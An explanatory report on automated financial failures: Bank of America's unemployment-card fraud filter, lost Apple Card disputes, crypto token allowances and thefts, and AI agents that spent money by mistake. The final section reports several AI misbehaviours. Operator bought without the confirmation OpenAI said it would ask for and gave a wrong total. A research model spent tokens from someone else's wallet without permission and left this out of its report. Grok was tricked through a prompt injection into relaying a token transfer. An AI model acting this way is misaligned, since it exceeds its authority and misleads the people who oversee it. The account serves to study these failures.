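During the pandemic, Bank of America paid unemployment benefits on prepaid debit cards for 12 states. Each state decided who qualified and sent the money. The bank issued the cards, ran the accounts and handled reports of theft. National unemployment reached 14.7 percent in April 2020, and millions of newly unemployed people applied for benefits.

Fraud grew as well, and the CFPB's *Federal Regulators Fine Bank of America $225 Million Over Botched Disbursement* describes two kinds. Thieves stole from eligible people's cards. Other criminals obtained benefits they were not entitled to, then falsely reported thefts to get more money. In both cases, the bank received a claim from a cardholder that someone else had made a withdrawal.

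Until late September 2020, the bank might investigate such a claim by comparing the location of the withdrawal with the customer's home and habits, checking camera footage from its own ATMs, or contacting the customer. Claims surged that summer. On September 28, the bank began running every claim through an automated filter with three indicators. If a claim met any of them, the bank concluded that no error had occurred and did not investigate further. It also froze the account, so the customer could not spend the remaining benefits or receive new ones.

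The bank had reason to expect mistakes. In an internal presentation that month, it acknowledged that identifying fraud would take a detailed review of specific accounts, which the volume of claims made "unmanageable". The CFPB found that the bank wrongly refused about 188,000 claims before June 8, 2021, when it stopped relying on the filter alone.

The bank also applied the filter to old cases. It reversed permanent credits on more than 11,000 California claims, even though it had already told the customers that it had investigated and paid their claims. Until at least December 2021, it corrected these reversals only for customers who asked. The CFPB called this practice abusive because customers could not protect themselves from it.

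### Why a simple filter refuses so many honest people

The harm from a filter depends on how many of the claims are false. Suppose a bank receives 100,000 claims and refuses every one that its filter flags. The filter flags 90 percent of the false claims and 15 percent of the honest ones.

| Share of claims that are false | False claims refused | Honest claims refused | Honest claims as a share of refusals |
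|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4,500 | 14,250 | 76% |
| 20% | 18,000 | 12,000 | 40% |
| 50% | 45,000 | 7,500 | 14% |

The filter is equally accurate in all three rows. When few claims are false, most of the people refused are honest, because there are far more honest people to flag by mistake.

Refusing a claim whenever any one of several indicators flags it makes false alarms more common. If three independent indicators each flag half of the false claims and 5 percent of the honest ones, together they flag about 88 percent of the false claims and 14 percent of the honest ones. The bank would catch many more false claims than with a single indicator, but it would also refuse nearly three times as many honest customers.

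A surge in claims does not show which row of the table applies to a bank. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California, in *In re Bank of America California Unemployment Benefits Litigation*, described "a wave of transaction fraud" against the state's benefit programs in mid-2020. Theft from eligible cardholders increases the number of honest claims, so a bank that treats a surge as a sign of dishonest customers may refuse claims from theft victims.

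The CFPB's findings do not show how many refusals were correct, so the filter's error rate is unknown, though it may have been very high for some kinds of claim. In a class action over the California cards, the plaintiffs allege that the bank used the filter to refuse all claims about unauthorized ATM transactions, according to Altshuler Berzon's *Federal District Court Denies Bank of America's Summary Judgment Motion*, an account by lawyers on the plaintiffs' side. If so, the filter's false-alarm rate for ATM claims was 100 percent, and it did not separate honest ATM claims from false ones.

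Even a fairly inaccurate filter can help a bank choose which claims to investigate. In the table's middle row, the bank could pay the 70,000 unflagged claims, of which 2,000 would be false, and investigate the other 30,000. That would cut its investigations by 70 percent without letting software refuse anyone. But Regulation E generally requires the bank to credit the customer provisionally during a long investigation, and a criminal could withdraw the money before the bank finished.

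### Frozen accounts

A false alarm could cut a customer off from much more money than they had disputed. Someone who reported a $300 theft from a card that still held $1,500 could lose access to the $1,500 and to every later payment onto the card, which would leave them worse off than if they had not reported the theft.

Customers went without their benefits for weeks and sometimes months. Some missed utility payments, and some faced eviction, foreclosure or car repossession. From October 4 to December 2, 2020, a malfunction also kept the bank from freezing accounts that the filter had flagged. After discovering the problem, the bank froze most of them around December 17, so some customers lost access more than two months after it had refused their claims.

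The bank made these mistakes hard to correct. In California, its refusal letters did not mention the freeze. Customers could not report a theft online or at a branch, and from September to December 2020 they waited more than an hour on average to speak to the only department that could take a claim.

To unfreeze an account, a Californian generally had to prove their identity again to the state's Employment Development Department (EDD), which in August 2020 was answering and resolving only 1 percent of its calls. The bank had been in contact with the EDD all summer, often weekly, but did not tell it about the filter before starting to use it. Customers could avoid the EDD only if their complaints of hardship reached the bank's executives through a legislator, a lawyer, a legal aid group or the media. Betterment's credits to clients had also depended partly on who complained.

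In March 2021 the bank switched from freezing accounts to blocking cards, and let customers remove a block by verifying their identity with the bank itself. On June 1, a federal court prohibited the bank from considering the filter's results when it resolved Californians' claims (*Yick v. Bank of America* (2021)). A week later, the bank stopped relying on the filter alone in all the states.

### The bank's defense, and who was repaid

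Bank of America blamed "unprecedented criminal activity" in a statement to Banking Dive. It had paid more than $250 billion in pandemic unemployment benefits to over 14 million people. In 2020 it told California legislators that criminals had stolen more than $2 billion from the state's unemployment fund, and it flagged 640,000 accounts as suspicious. A spokesperson also said the states were responsible for approving applications, according to The Wealth Advisor.

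The fraud was real, and the bank did not cause the states to approve false applications. But the law still makes the bank responsible for investigating whether a thief emptied a cardholder's account, which is a separate question from whether an applicant deserved benefits.

The argument about volume is stronger. If each investigation took two hours, the 188,000 wrongly refused claims alone would have taken about 260 people working full time for the 36 weeks the filter ran. The bank would have needed more staff to investigate the claims it was right to refuse, and would have had to train them during a pandemic. That would have been difficult, but probably not impossible for a bank with $2.5 trillion in assets.

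Bank of America paid a $100 million penalty to the CFPB and $125 million to the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The OCC (2022) also found weaknesses in the bank's risk management and internal controls. Both agencies ordered the bank to compensate harmed customers, which the CFPB expected to cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

As redress, the bank had to repay customers for the transactions it had wrongly refused to refund, and pay each affected customer a lump sum for the harm caused by losing access to the account. Customers who had lost more could submit evidence to an independent administrator. Digit's redress, by comparison, covered only the refused fee, not its consequences. The CFPB also barred the bank from using an automated filter as the sole reason to refuse a claim or freeze an account in its unemployment card program.

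The OCC ended its order in June 2026 (Hill, 2026, *BofA Exits Biden-Era OCC Order Over Pandemic Relief Lapses*). In the California litigation, a federal judge certified five classes of cardholders in June 2025 (Perera, 2025, *BofA Benefit Card Recipents Get Cert. In Covid Fraud MDL*). Certification lets the plaintiffs sue as groups but does not decide whether they are right.

In December 2023 the CFPB found that US Bank, like Bank of America, had left unemployment cardholders without an adequate way to verify their identities and regain access to their money. The agency released US Bank from the resulting order several years early, according to Bloomberg Government's *Apple, US Bank Latest to Exit CFPB Enforcement Actions Early* (2025).

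### How Apple Card disputes disappeared

Apple and Goldman Sachs introduced the Apple Card on August 20, 2019. Goldman lent the money and investigated disputes, while Apple designed the iPhone software that customers used to manage the card and report problems.

Different rules apply to the Apple Card because it is a credit card. Under Regulation Z, which implements the Truth in Lending Act, a lender must acknowledge a written dispute within 30 days and resolve it within two billing cycles, or 90 days at most. Until then, it may not report the customer to a credit bureau for failing to pay the disputed amount.

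At first, a customer disputed a charge by selecting it, tapping "Report an Issue" and choosing the type of problem. The phone then opened Apple's Messages app with a prewritten message, and sending it connected the customer to Goldman. On June 25, 2020, Apple added a second form for some types of problem. The customer received a link to it after sending the message, with the words "Ok. We'll need a little more information about this transaction."

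If the customer did not complete the second form, Apple did not send the dispute to Goldman. The CFPB found that this happened to tens of thousands of disputes through at least July 2021. Neither company contacted these customers again or investigated their disputes.

Suppose a customer disputed an $80 charge in July 2020 and sent the message but overlooked the link. The customer would reasonably think Goldman was looking into it. Goldman would have received nothing, so it would expect the customer to pay the $80 as usual and might report them to a credit bureau if they didn't.

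The card agreement and monthly statements told customers that they could use Messages to raise a dispute, so the first message could already count as legal notice. Neither Apple nor Goldman made clear that a dispute would go no further without the second form. Apple could argue that an investigator needs details, and that some people who ignored the form had probably settled with the merchant or changed their minds. But it could have sent the incomplete disputes to Goldman, which could then have asked for whatever was missing.

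### The warning before launch

Goldman also often mishandled the disputes that did reach it. The CFPB blamed "widespread mistakes" by the bank's technology, internal processes and staff between August 2019 and at least December 2021. About 157,000 acknowledgments and about 145,000 letters explaining Goldman's decisions were late or never sent. The bank also held customers liable in tens of thousands of cases of alleged unauthorized use without a reasonable investigation.

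Four days before the launch, a presentation to Goldman's board said that the disputes system was "not fully ready" because of technological problems, but also that there were "no significant impediments to launch". Earlier presentations had noted the tight schedule and said that customer numbers might grow faster than in any previous credit card launch.

The contract let Apple seek $25 million for each 90-day delay that Goldman caused, but it set no fixed amount for mishandled disputes. The launch was already more than five months behind its target of March 1, 2019. Chopra said in *Prepared Remarks of CFPB Director Rohit Chopra* that Goldman made a business decision to launch despite the warning. But the warning concerned Goldman's system, and postponing the launch would not have prevented the fault in the form that Apple added ten months later.

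In October 2024 the CFPB ordered Goldman to pay a $45 million penalty and at least $19.8 million in redress, and Apple to pay a $25 million penalty. These sums also reflect findings that both companies misled customers about interest-free installments for Apple devices, and that Goldman misled them about refunds. Customers whose early disputes Goldman had rejected were to receive a notice that the decision might have been wrong, and would have 120 days to ask for another review. The CFPB (2025) ended Apple's order after 11 months and waived any alleged failure to comply with it.

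### Refusing a claim and losing one

Bank of America's customers received refusals they could challenge, although the bank made that difficult. Apple Card customers whose disputes never reached Goldman had no decision to challenge and might wait months before suspecting a problem.

Companies also need different checks to find the two kinds of failure. A bank can estimate its false-alarm rate by having staff investigate a random sample of refused claims. The same review at Goldman would have missed the disputes that Apple never sent, because Goldman had no record of them, and Apple may have seen only unfinished forms. To find them, someone had to compare customers' messages with the cases Goldman opened, much as ACI must now compare the files it sends with its bank's records. A difference of even a few hundred in the first weeks would have pointed to the new form.

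Under one provision of its order, Goldman must credit a customer with the full disputed amount and any related charges if it fails to acknowledge a written dispute on time, whether or not the claim is valid. This addresses claims that nobody receives, which better filters and more investigators do not help with. Goldman will sometimes pay claims it could have refused, but it now loses money when it overlooks a dispute. The requirement does not bind Goldman's successors, however, and JPMorgan Chase is preparing to take over the card, according to EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Plans Card Succession as Allison Beer Prepares to Leave*.

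## Crypto token allowances and trading bots

Nobody can normally reverse a completed transfer on a public blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers maintain together, whereas a bank customer can dispute a withdrawal and a company can reverse a mistaken ACH file. Even so, by July 2021, users of almost three million accounts on Ethereum, the largest blockchain that runs programs, had let applications withdraw their assets without limit.

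### How a token allowance works

Many assets on Ethereum are tokens, such as USDC, which is designed to be worth one US dollar. Each token has its own program, which keeps one list of how much each account owns and another of how much each account allows others to withdraw. *Approve Once, Regret Forever* (Ruaro, Gritti and colleagues, 2025) describes how the lists work together.

Suppose a user allows an exchange application to withdraw up to 200 USDC. The token's program records the allowance, but no money moves. When the application withdraws 150 USDC, the program checks that the allowance and the user's balance are both large enough, then reduces each by 150. The application can withdraw the other 50 at any time until the user sets the allowance to zero. The user can do that without the application's help, but has to pay a network fee.

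A token allowance is stricter than an ACH debit in one way, because the token's program checks every withdrawal against the user's limit. Beyond that, it checks only which application is making the withdrawal. The application sets the recipient, and an ordinary allowance has no end date. An attacker who controls an approved application's withdrawals can therefore send users' tokens to any address.

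### Why applications ask for unlimited amounts

A user who approves only the amount needed today must pay for another approval next time. To avoid that fee and the extra step, applications commonly request an allowance equal to the largest number the token's program can store, which is effectively unlimited.

Unlimited approval puts the user's whole balance of the approved token at risk, including anything added later. If someone with 5,000 USDC gives an exchange application unlimited approval, trades 200 and never returns, the application can still withdraw the remaining 4,800. If the user receives another 10,000 a year later, the application can withdraw 14,800. If the user had approved exactly 200, the application could not have withdrawn anything more after the trade.

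An allowance can also remain active after the company behind an application shuts down. BarnBridge, a financial application on Ethereum, shut down in 2023, but its programs kept running. In July 2026 an attacker cheaply bought enough votes to control the abandoned project, then took about $777,000 from people who had never revoked their allowances, according to *Approval Hacks & Exploits*, a list kept by Revoke.cash, a service for cancelling allowances.

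### How common unlimited approvals are

In *Penny Wise and Pound Foolish*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2022) searched all Ethereum transactions up to July 31, 2021 and found 25.4 million approvals. About 60 percent were unlimited under a strict definition. Another 23 percent were for amounts large enough to be unlimited in practice. Fewer than 2 percent set an allowance to zero.

All 22 applications the researchers examined asked for unlimited approval, and only two let users change the amount. Two others, Curve and Yearn, displayed the amount the user wanted to spend but requested unlimited approval. Three of nine popular wallets, the apps people use to approve transactions, let users lower the amount.

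The researchers also followed 1.5 million approval histories for ten popular application-token pairs. In 46 percent, the user approved once and the application withdrew once. In another 20 percent, the application never withdrew. Only 0.2 percent followed what the researchers considered good practice, which meant approving the exact amount spent or revoking the permission afterward.

Wang and colleagues classed 22 percent of users of three leading tokens as high risk. Anyone with both a balance and an active allowance counted, even if the approved application was perfectly secure. The figure measures how many people could lose money if an application failed, not how likely a failure was.

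Ruaro and colleagues collected 78.6 million approvals up to March 2024, covering 424,676 approved accounts, nearly all of them programs. They built a tool to find flaws that let an outsider control withdrawals, and tested its attacks on a private copy of the blockchain. The tool produced working attacks against 410 programs, about one in a thousand, with $3.4 million at risk. The true number is probably higher, because the tool also flagged thousands of programs it could not attack automatically, and the researchers found that some of these were vulnerable when they checked a sample by hand.

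Unlimited approvals remain common. *WalletProbe* (2025) counted 1.15 million on Ethereum between April 2024 and April 2025, but that count doesn't show whether their share has fallen since 2021.

Revoke.cash puts total thefts involving approvals at more than $356 million since 2020. This includes thefts through hijacked websites and stolen administrator credentials, and some money taken from applications' own funds rather than users' wallets. Annual losses vary greatly. *2025*, a Revoke.cash review (Kalis, 2025), reported $80 million for 2024 but just over $6 million for 2025. The incidents Revoke.cash lists for 2026 add up to about $25 million. BadgerDAO alone accounts for almost a third of the total since 2020.

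### BadgerDAO: approvals given to a thief

BadgerDAO ran an application for earning returns on tokens backed by bitcoin. In late 2021 an attacker used a compromised credential to add code to its website, according to CoinDesk's *BadgerDAO Reveals Details of How It Was Hacked for $120M* (2021). The code made some visitors' wallets request an additional approval, which let the attacker withdraw their tokens. Because the request appeared on the genuine website, visitors had good reason to trust it.

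The attacker could wait before using the approvals. TRM Labs' *TRM Investigates* suggests the compromise may have begun on November 20. The main withdrawals started just after midnight UTC on December 2, according to Rekt's *Badger*, so the attacker may have spent 12 days collecting permissions. During that time, victims would have seen nothing missing from their accounts.

Once BadgerDAO learned of the losses, it quickly froze all its vaults, the programs that held customers' deposits. The attacker's transactions began to fail about 2 hours and 20 minutes after they had started. The freeze worked because most of the stolen assets were vault deposits, which BadgerDAO's programs could stop from moving. BadgerDAO could not have frozen ordinary tokens in a customer's wallet.

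BadgerDAO first put the loss at $10 million, according to Blockworks' *Hackers Steal $115 Million From Users of Bitcoin DeFi-focused BadgerDAO*. It later said the attacker had taken $130 million, of which about $9 million was recoverable because it had not left the vaults. The remaining $121 million matches the figure in Seifert's analysis for Microsoft, *‘Ice phishing’ on the blockchain*. Revoke.cash lists $111 million, perhaps because it subtracted the $9 million from a total that already excluded it. A single transaction took more than 900 bitcoin, worth roughly $50 million, or about 40 percent of the net loss.

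The members of BadgerDAO, a decentralized autonomous organization, vote on how to use its money, so it was up to them whether to repay the victims. Most of them had lost nothing. Two weeks after the theft, CoinDesk (2021) reported that the treasury could not afford to repay everyone at once. Members were debating whether to compensate the victims at all, how much to pay, and whether to pay in BadgerDAO's own tokens or out of future earnings. By contrast, a bank customer tricked by a fraudster into sharing a login would have had a legal claim against the bank.

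### 3Commas: a leak the company denied

3Commas offered trading bots, programs that buy and sell cryptocurrency in customers' accounts at exchanges such as Binance and KuCoin. Each customer created an API key, a credential that lets outside software use the account, and gave it to 3Commas. A single leak at a company that stores such keys for many customers can expose all of their accounts.

A leaked API key can cause losses even if it permits only trading. According to the blog cryptoeazy (2022), one Binance customer said an intruder had used a leaked key to buy little-traded coins and push up their price. Someone who already owned those coins could then sell them at a profit, without withdrawing anything from the victim's account.

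The first reported cases involved three customers of the exchange FTX in October 2022, according to Blockworks' *Crypto Trading Bot Platform 3Commas Rocked By Critical API Leak*. More customers complained in early December. Unchained reported losses of $155,000 and $450,000. It also reported the case of a trader known as CoinMamba, whose stolen API key was more than two years old. CoinMamba had given the key only to 3Commas and no longer used the service.

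3Commas chief executive Yuriy Sorokin denied on December 10 that the company had leaked any data and blamed phishing, ForkLog reported. He also said that screenshots supposedly showing poor security were fake. On December 21, the company still said there was no evidence of a leak, according to Unchained.

A week later, an anonymous Twitter user published about 100,000 keys, and Sorokin confirmed that they came from 3Commas. By then, a group of traders had reported losses of about $22 million (SiliconANGLE's *Crypto trading service 3Commas confirms massive API key leak from hack* (2022)).

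3Commas then asked the exchanges to cancel every key connected to its service. It could have done so on December 10, while it was still investigating. If the investigation had then found no leak, customers would have lost some trading time and had to create new keys. By denying the leak, the company gave customers who had never fallen for phishing a reason to leave their keys active for another 18 days.

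Old keys needed a separate safeguard. 3Commas could have deleted the keys of customers who had stopped using its bots, and the exchanges could have cancelled keys that went unused for a few months. Either measure might have protected CoinMamba.

By December 29, Sorokin had not said whether 3Commas would refund anyone, according to Coinspeaker's *3Commas Finally Admits Latest API Keys Leak Was Its Fault* (2022). Binance refused to reimburse the customer who had complained about the little-traded coins, and closed the account. Its chief executive, Changpeng Zhao, said the exchange could not verify the loss and that if it paid, it would "just be paying for users to lose their API keys". Binance had reason to worry about false claims, but its refusal left the customer dependent on a company that was still denying responsibility.

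### Getting money back when transfers are final

*Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (Marino and Juels, 2025) explains that exchanges and companies that hold customers' crypto keep some control, as do the issuers of some tokens, who can freeze them. Victims have also recovered money in less formal ways. The examples below come from Revoke.cash.

| Remedy | Example | Result |
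|---|---|---|
| A token's issuer freezes stolen funds | Ledger Connect Kit, 2023 | Tether froze about $27,000 of $610,000 |
| The company uses the flaw to move users' money to safety | Sorbet Finance, 2021 | Rescuers saved about $26 million; attackers took $744,000 |
| The company lets the thief keep a reward for returning the rest | Seneca, 2024 | The thief returned about 80% of $6.4 million |
| The company repays users | Unizen, 2024 | Users got refunds, partly funded by a loan from the chief executive |
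| Police seize the money | StableMagnet, 2021 | UK police seized about $22 million, but there is little confirmation of repayments |

Moving users' money to safety can reveal the flaw that put it at risk. When the exchange Bancor did this in 2020, automated trading programs copied its transactions and took about $135,000.

Refunds are most realistic when the loss is small compared with the company's resources. In October 2023 attackers exploited flaws in two trading bots, taking about $500,000 from Maestro users and $640,000 from Unibot users who had approved the bots to move their tokens. Maestro fixed its flaw within 30 minutes and Unibot took about nine hours to halt trading, but both repaid their users. BadgerDAO could not do the same after a loss roughly 200 times as large.

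### What caps and end dates change

Two later thefts show the value of capped approvals. In July 2024 attackers took about $11.6 million from users of LI.FI, a service for moving and exchanging tokens, but only from those who had given it unlimited approval. In January 2026 attackers took $13.4 million from users of another exchange service, SwapNet, who had switched off a default setting that approved one trade at a time.

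Caps cost frequent users more. If each approval costs $2, someone who trades every week pays $104 a year for separate approvals, compared with $2 for one unlimited approval. For a user with $5,000 at risk, the extra $102 is worthwhile on average only if the yearly chance of losing everything is above about 2 percent. A person who trades once pays for one approval either way, so making it unlimited saves nothing. Almost half of the histories in the 2022 study show only one trade.

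Ethereum also has methods that let users sign a permission without paying a separate fee each time. *Signed but Unbound* (You, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) compared what different methods enforce, using copies of programs in use. In the table, every limited permission is for the exact amount of one payment.

| Method | Limits the amount | Fixes the recipient | Ends on a set date | Leaves an allowance after payment |
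|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited approval | No | No | No | Yes |
| Exact approval | Yes | No | No | No |
| Signed permit | Yes | No | No | No |
| Permit2 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Signed transfer | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

A signed permit has a deadline, but it only limits when the allowance can be activated. An application that activates it in time can withdraw the money much later. In one test in *Signed, Valid, and Unauthorized* (2026), a program withdrew 285 USDC this way, 30 days after the user's intended end date.

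Permit2, a program from the exchange Uniswap, enforces a deadline for the withdrawal itself. But the user must first approve Permit2, usually for an unlimited amount, so a thief who tricks the user into signing a new permission can use that approval to withdraw tokens. A signed transfer avoids this problem by authorizing one payment to a named recipient within a set period. Some AI agents that hold crypto wallets already pay this way, and ordinary payment companies are also adopting permissions that expire.

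Revoking old approvals has also become easier. Since 2025, Revoke.cash has let users cancel many at once for $1.50, using a new Ethereum feature called EIP-7702. But the feature lets a user's account run a program's code, which can be a much broader permission than an allowance. *Revealing the Dark Side of Smart Accounts* found that more than 63 percent of transactions granting this permission were associated with attacks.

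A cap or a short time limit on each approval would have reduced the harm at BadgerDAO, where the attacker may have held some approvals for days before using them. But the attacker wrote the requests and would not have included strict limits, so the victims' wallets would have had to impose them, for instance by capping every approval by default and ending it after an hour. *WalletProbe* found 20 browser wallets that did not even warn users about some unlimited approvals, because their checks recognized one way of writing the request but not another with the same effect.

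## AI agents that spent or sent money by mistake

The software used by Digit, Betterment and the payday lenders followed rules written by engineers, even when those rules were bad for customers. An AI agent works out its own steps from a request in ordinary language, so it can make a payment that nobody programmed and the user never asked for.

Few cases of AI agents spending or sending money by mistake have been publicly documented. The two best documented are a $31.43 grocery order in February 2025 and a February 2026 transfer of cryptocurrency worth about $441,000 on paper.

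### What changes when a language model chooses the payment

An agent works in a loop. The language model receives the developer's instructions and the user's request, and produces a next step, such as opening a web page or clicking a button. Ordinary software carries out that step and returns the result to the model as text. This repeats until the model outputs a message that the task is complete or a question for the user.

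Digit's formula could only calculate an amount to save. An agent with a browser and a saved card can buy anything sold on the websites it visits, and the user's request may not make clear whether it should buy something. Someone who asks an agent to "sort out dinner for six on Friday" might want suggestions, a restaurant reservation or $200 of groceries. An ACH authorization avoids most of this ambiguity because it names the company and limits the amounts and dates.

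Developers cannot test every sequence of steps an agent might take. Websites change, and language models choose their output partly at random, so the same request can lead to different actions on different days. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?* that researchers from Microsoft, Google DeepMind and elsewhere argue that better training makes failures rarer but cannot eliminate them. FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, has warned those firms about agents that act "beyond the user's actual or intended scope and authority".

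Web pages, emails and social media posts reach an agent's model in the same form as the user's request, so the model may follow an instruction in them as if the user had written it. Security researchers call an attack that exploits this a prompt injection. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay a plumber's $180 invoice, but someone has added a line to the invoice with a new price of $480 and a different bank account. The agent might send $480 to that account, whereas a program that reads the amount and account from a stored record would ignore the added line.

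### Four incidents

Four incidents are public in enough detail to reconstruct. Only Operator's grocery order spent an ordinary customer's money.

| | Operator | Lobstar Wilde | Grok's wallet | OpenAI research model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | February 2025 | February 2026 | May 2026 | June 2026 |
| Request | Find the cheapest eggs | A stranger asked for about $320 | A stranger asked for a translation | Get an app running on a test network |
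| What the agent did | Bought a dozen eggs | Sent its entire holding of one token | Relayed an order to send tokens | Spent tokens from someone else's wallet |
| Amount | $31.43 | About $441,000 on paper | $150,000 to $200,000 | Little real value |
| Whose money | A newspaper columnist's | Mostly a gift from strangers to the agent's wallet | Unclear | An unidentified wallet holder's |
| Returned | No refund reported | No | About 80 percent | No repayment reported |

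### Operator and the $31 eggs

OpenAI's Operator, an agent that used a web browser much as a person would, made an unwanted purchase that technology columnist Geoffrey Fowler described in The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT’s new ‘agent’ manage my life* (2025). The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1028* dates the purchase to February 7, 2025. Operator was available as a preview to ChatGPT Pro subscribers, who paid $200 a month.

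Fowler asked Operator to look for the cheapest dozen eggs available for delivery and gave it an address. He logged in to his grocery delivery accounts so it could search. The accounts had saved credit cards, so logging in also let Operator pay, which Fowler did not consider at the time.

Operator first found eggs for $5.99 on Mercato, which had a $20 minimum order. Fowler said it could add more eggs to check the final price, but it switched to Instacart. He walked away from the computer, and a few minutes later his credit card app alerted him to a purchase.

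The eggs cost $13.19, more than twice the Mercato price. Operator also paid $7.99 for delivery, $4 in service fees, a $3 priority fee, a $3 tip and 25 cents for a bag. Fowler would presumably not have wanted priority delivery even if he had asked Operator to buy the cheapest eggs. Operator then reported a total of $19.68, which was $11.75 too low. Fowler thought Instacart's checkout page had probably obscured some of the fees.

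OpenAI's launch announcement, quoted by Futurism, said that Operator "should ask for approval" before any significant action, "such as submitting an order". OpenAI told Fowler that Operator had made a mistake and that the company was examining why Operator "occasionally doesn't send confirmations", which suggests that Fowler's case was not the first.

OpenAI did not tell Fowler what caused the error, but it said it was improving the detection of ambiguous situations in which "the model should default to asking for user input". This suggests that the model itself decided when to ask. If so, the safeguard was weak because it depended on the judgment it was supposed to check. A model that wrongly concludes that the user wants to buy eggs may also conclude that it doesn't need to ask. Separate software could have held every order until Fowler approved it.

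Operator had a stricter rule for banks and other highly sensitive sites, where it stopped working unless the user watched the browser. The rule did not protect Fowler on Instacart, although an agent can also spend a customer's money on a shopping site that has a saved card.

Another of Fowler's tests shows how a misread page could lead to a bad payment. He asked Operator to find a cheaper internet plan, and it reported one for $13 a month. The page showed "-$13", meaning $13 less than the $68 he was paying. When Fowler asked for the full price, Operator gave the right total and noted that the price would rise by $16 after an introductory period. He was able to ask before signing up for anything, but he had no such chance with the eggs.

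OpenAI later built an agent into ChatGPT. According to AARP, an organization for older Americans, OpenAI said this agent would ask permission before making a purchase and was trained to refuse bank transfers. OpenAI had given much the same assurance about purchases for Operator, which then made one without permission.

### Lobstar Wilde and the 52 million tokens

Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, deliberately gave an agent called Lobstar Wilde its own money, a social media account and broad freedom to use both, whereas Fowler had not meant to let Operator buy anything. Pash told the story in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, under the name pashpashpash.

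Pash funded the agent's wallet with $50,000 in SOL, the currency of the Solana blockchain. In a post on February 20, 2026, he gave the agent the goal of becoming a millionaire, according to SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed*. Strangers soon created a token named after the agent and sent its wallet 5 percent of the supply, or about 52 million tokens. When people begged for money online, the agent bought a few hundred dollars' worth of the token and sent it to them with a mocking comment.

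The agent ran on a framework called OpenClaw. Its session then crashed because a tool name in the conversation exceeded a 200-character limit, and the model's provider rejected every further request. Pash started a new session and told the agent to read its old conversations. The agent picked up the habit of giving tokens away from them, but didn't learn that it already owned 52 million tokens.

A user on the social network X claimed to have an uncle with tetanus and asked the agent for 4 SOL, worth about $320. The agent bought roughly $300 of its token and checked its balance. It mistook its entire balance of about 52 million tokens, valued at $441,000, for the amount it had just bought, and sent the user all of it. At that valuation, $300 would have bought about 36,000 tokens.

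Digit overdrew customers because its software relied on an old balance, whereas Lobstar Wilde misinterpreted a current one. Comparing the balance before and after the purchase would have given Lobstar Wilde the right number.

To guard against lost memory, OpenClaw prompted the agent to save anything important to a file before shortening a long conversation. But the crash skipped that step, and the agent had never written down the size of its holding. A limit on each transfer would have been more reliable because it would not have depended on the agent's memory. The usual gifts were worth a few hundred dollars, so even a limit of $1,000 would have stopped this transfer. Pash had chosen to concentrate on the agent's personality and motivations more than on restrictions.

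#### How much the mistake cost

SolanaFloor valued the tokens at $441,000, Pash at about $450,000, and ForkLog at about $250,000. The agent could not have sold them for any of these amounts. The recipient sold them all within about 15 minutes for a reported $40,000. A new token has few buyers, so selling 5 percent of the supply at once drives the price down sharply.

Pash lost very little, because strangers had given the agent all the tokens it transferred except for about $300 worth that it had just bought. The recipient kept the proceeds, but the publicity increased trading in the token, and the agent's wallet earned a fee on each trade. According to Pash, the wallet held more than $300,000 by the end of the weekend.

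Some traders wondered whether the mistake was a publicity stunt. The transfer and the sale are visible on the blockchain, but the explanation about lost memory comes from Pash, whose agent profited from the attention. The crash probably was the cause, because his account is detailed and technically plausible, and it includes unflattering admissions, such as that he was using an old version of OpenClaw.

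### Grok's wallet and the message in Morse code

No attacker caused Lobstar Wilde's mistake, although the story about the sick uncle may well have been false. In May 2026, by contrast, an attacker used a prompt injection to take tokens from a wallet linked to Grok, xAI's chatbot.

Grok, xAI's chatbot, answers people's posts on X. Another company, Bankr, runs Bankrbot, a bot that carries out cryptocurrency transactions on request, and had automatically created a wallet for Grok's account. According to BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*, Bankr's founder said nobody at xAI administered the wallet and Grok's X account controlled it entirely. Anyone who could get Grok to post an order could therefore try to move the money.

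According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556*, the attacker sent the wallet a digital membership token for Bankr's club, then asked Grok to translate a message from Morse code and pass it to Bankrbot. The decoded message was an order to send 3 billion DRB tokens to a specified wallet, and Bankrbot carried it out.

Translating Morse code is a harmless task for a chatbot. The theft was possible because Bankrbot was designed to accept orders from the account that controlled a wallet, and it treated Grok's reply to a stranger as the wallet owner's decision. BeInCrypto reported that the gifted membership had helped unlock the transfer tools. That restriction offered little protection if a stranger could remove it by sending a gift. Asking Grok to confirm the transfer might not have helped either, since the attacker could have tried to get Grok to post the confirmation too.

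BeInCrypto valued the stolen tokens at roughly $150,000, and the AI Incident Database at about $200,000. The recipient sold them soon afterward. Bankr said that about 80 percent of the funds came back and that the rest was in dispute. At those valuations, the disputed part would be $30,000 to $40,000.

It is unclear who bore the loss, because xAI did not run the wallet. The AI Incident Database lists DRB holders among those harmed, perhaps because a large sale can lower the value of everyone else's tokens.

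### A research model that used someone else's wallet

*A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet* (Grigera Naón, 2026) describes a final case in which the agent had no standing authority, because nobody had given it permission to spend anything.

On June 26, 2026, OpenAI asked an internal research model to update a cryptocurrency trading app and get it running on Sepolia, a test version of Ethereum. Running the code required a fee in Sepolia's tokens, which have little real-world value. The model tried and failed to get free tokens from developer services. It then wrote a program to check 362 wallet addresses whose recovery phrases (the words that unlock a wallet) were public. One wallet held enough tokens, and the model used them to pay the fee.

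OpenAI's logs show that the model considered whether it had permission and decided that the spending was acceptable because the phrase was public and the tokens had no cash value. It then left the spending out of its final report. OpenAI discovered the spending 91 days later, on September 25, while auditing earlier runs.

OpenAI concluded that a model can decide that spending is harmless and go ahead without the owner's permission. The reasoning did little damage in this case because the model was roughly right about the value of the tokens. It would be expensive if a model mistook real money for test money. OpenAI has since added protections to keep models offline in similar tests, and alerts for security staff if one connects without permission.

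Operator also reported its spending incorrectly, though it did disclose the purchase. Fowler learned of the purchase within minutes only because his credit card app sent a separate alert. People who let agents spend money need a payment record that does not come from the agent.

### How small the public record is

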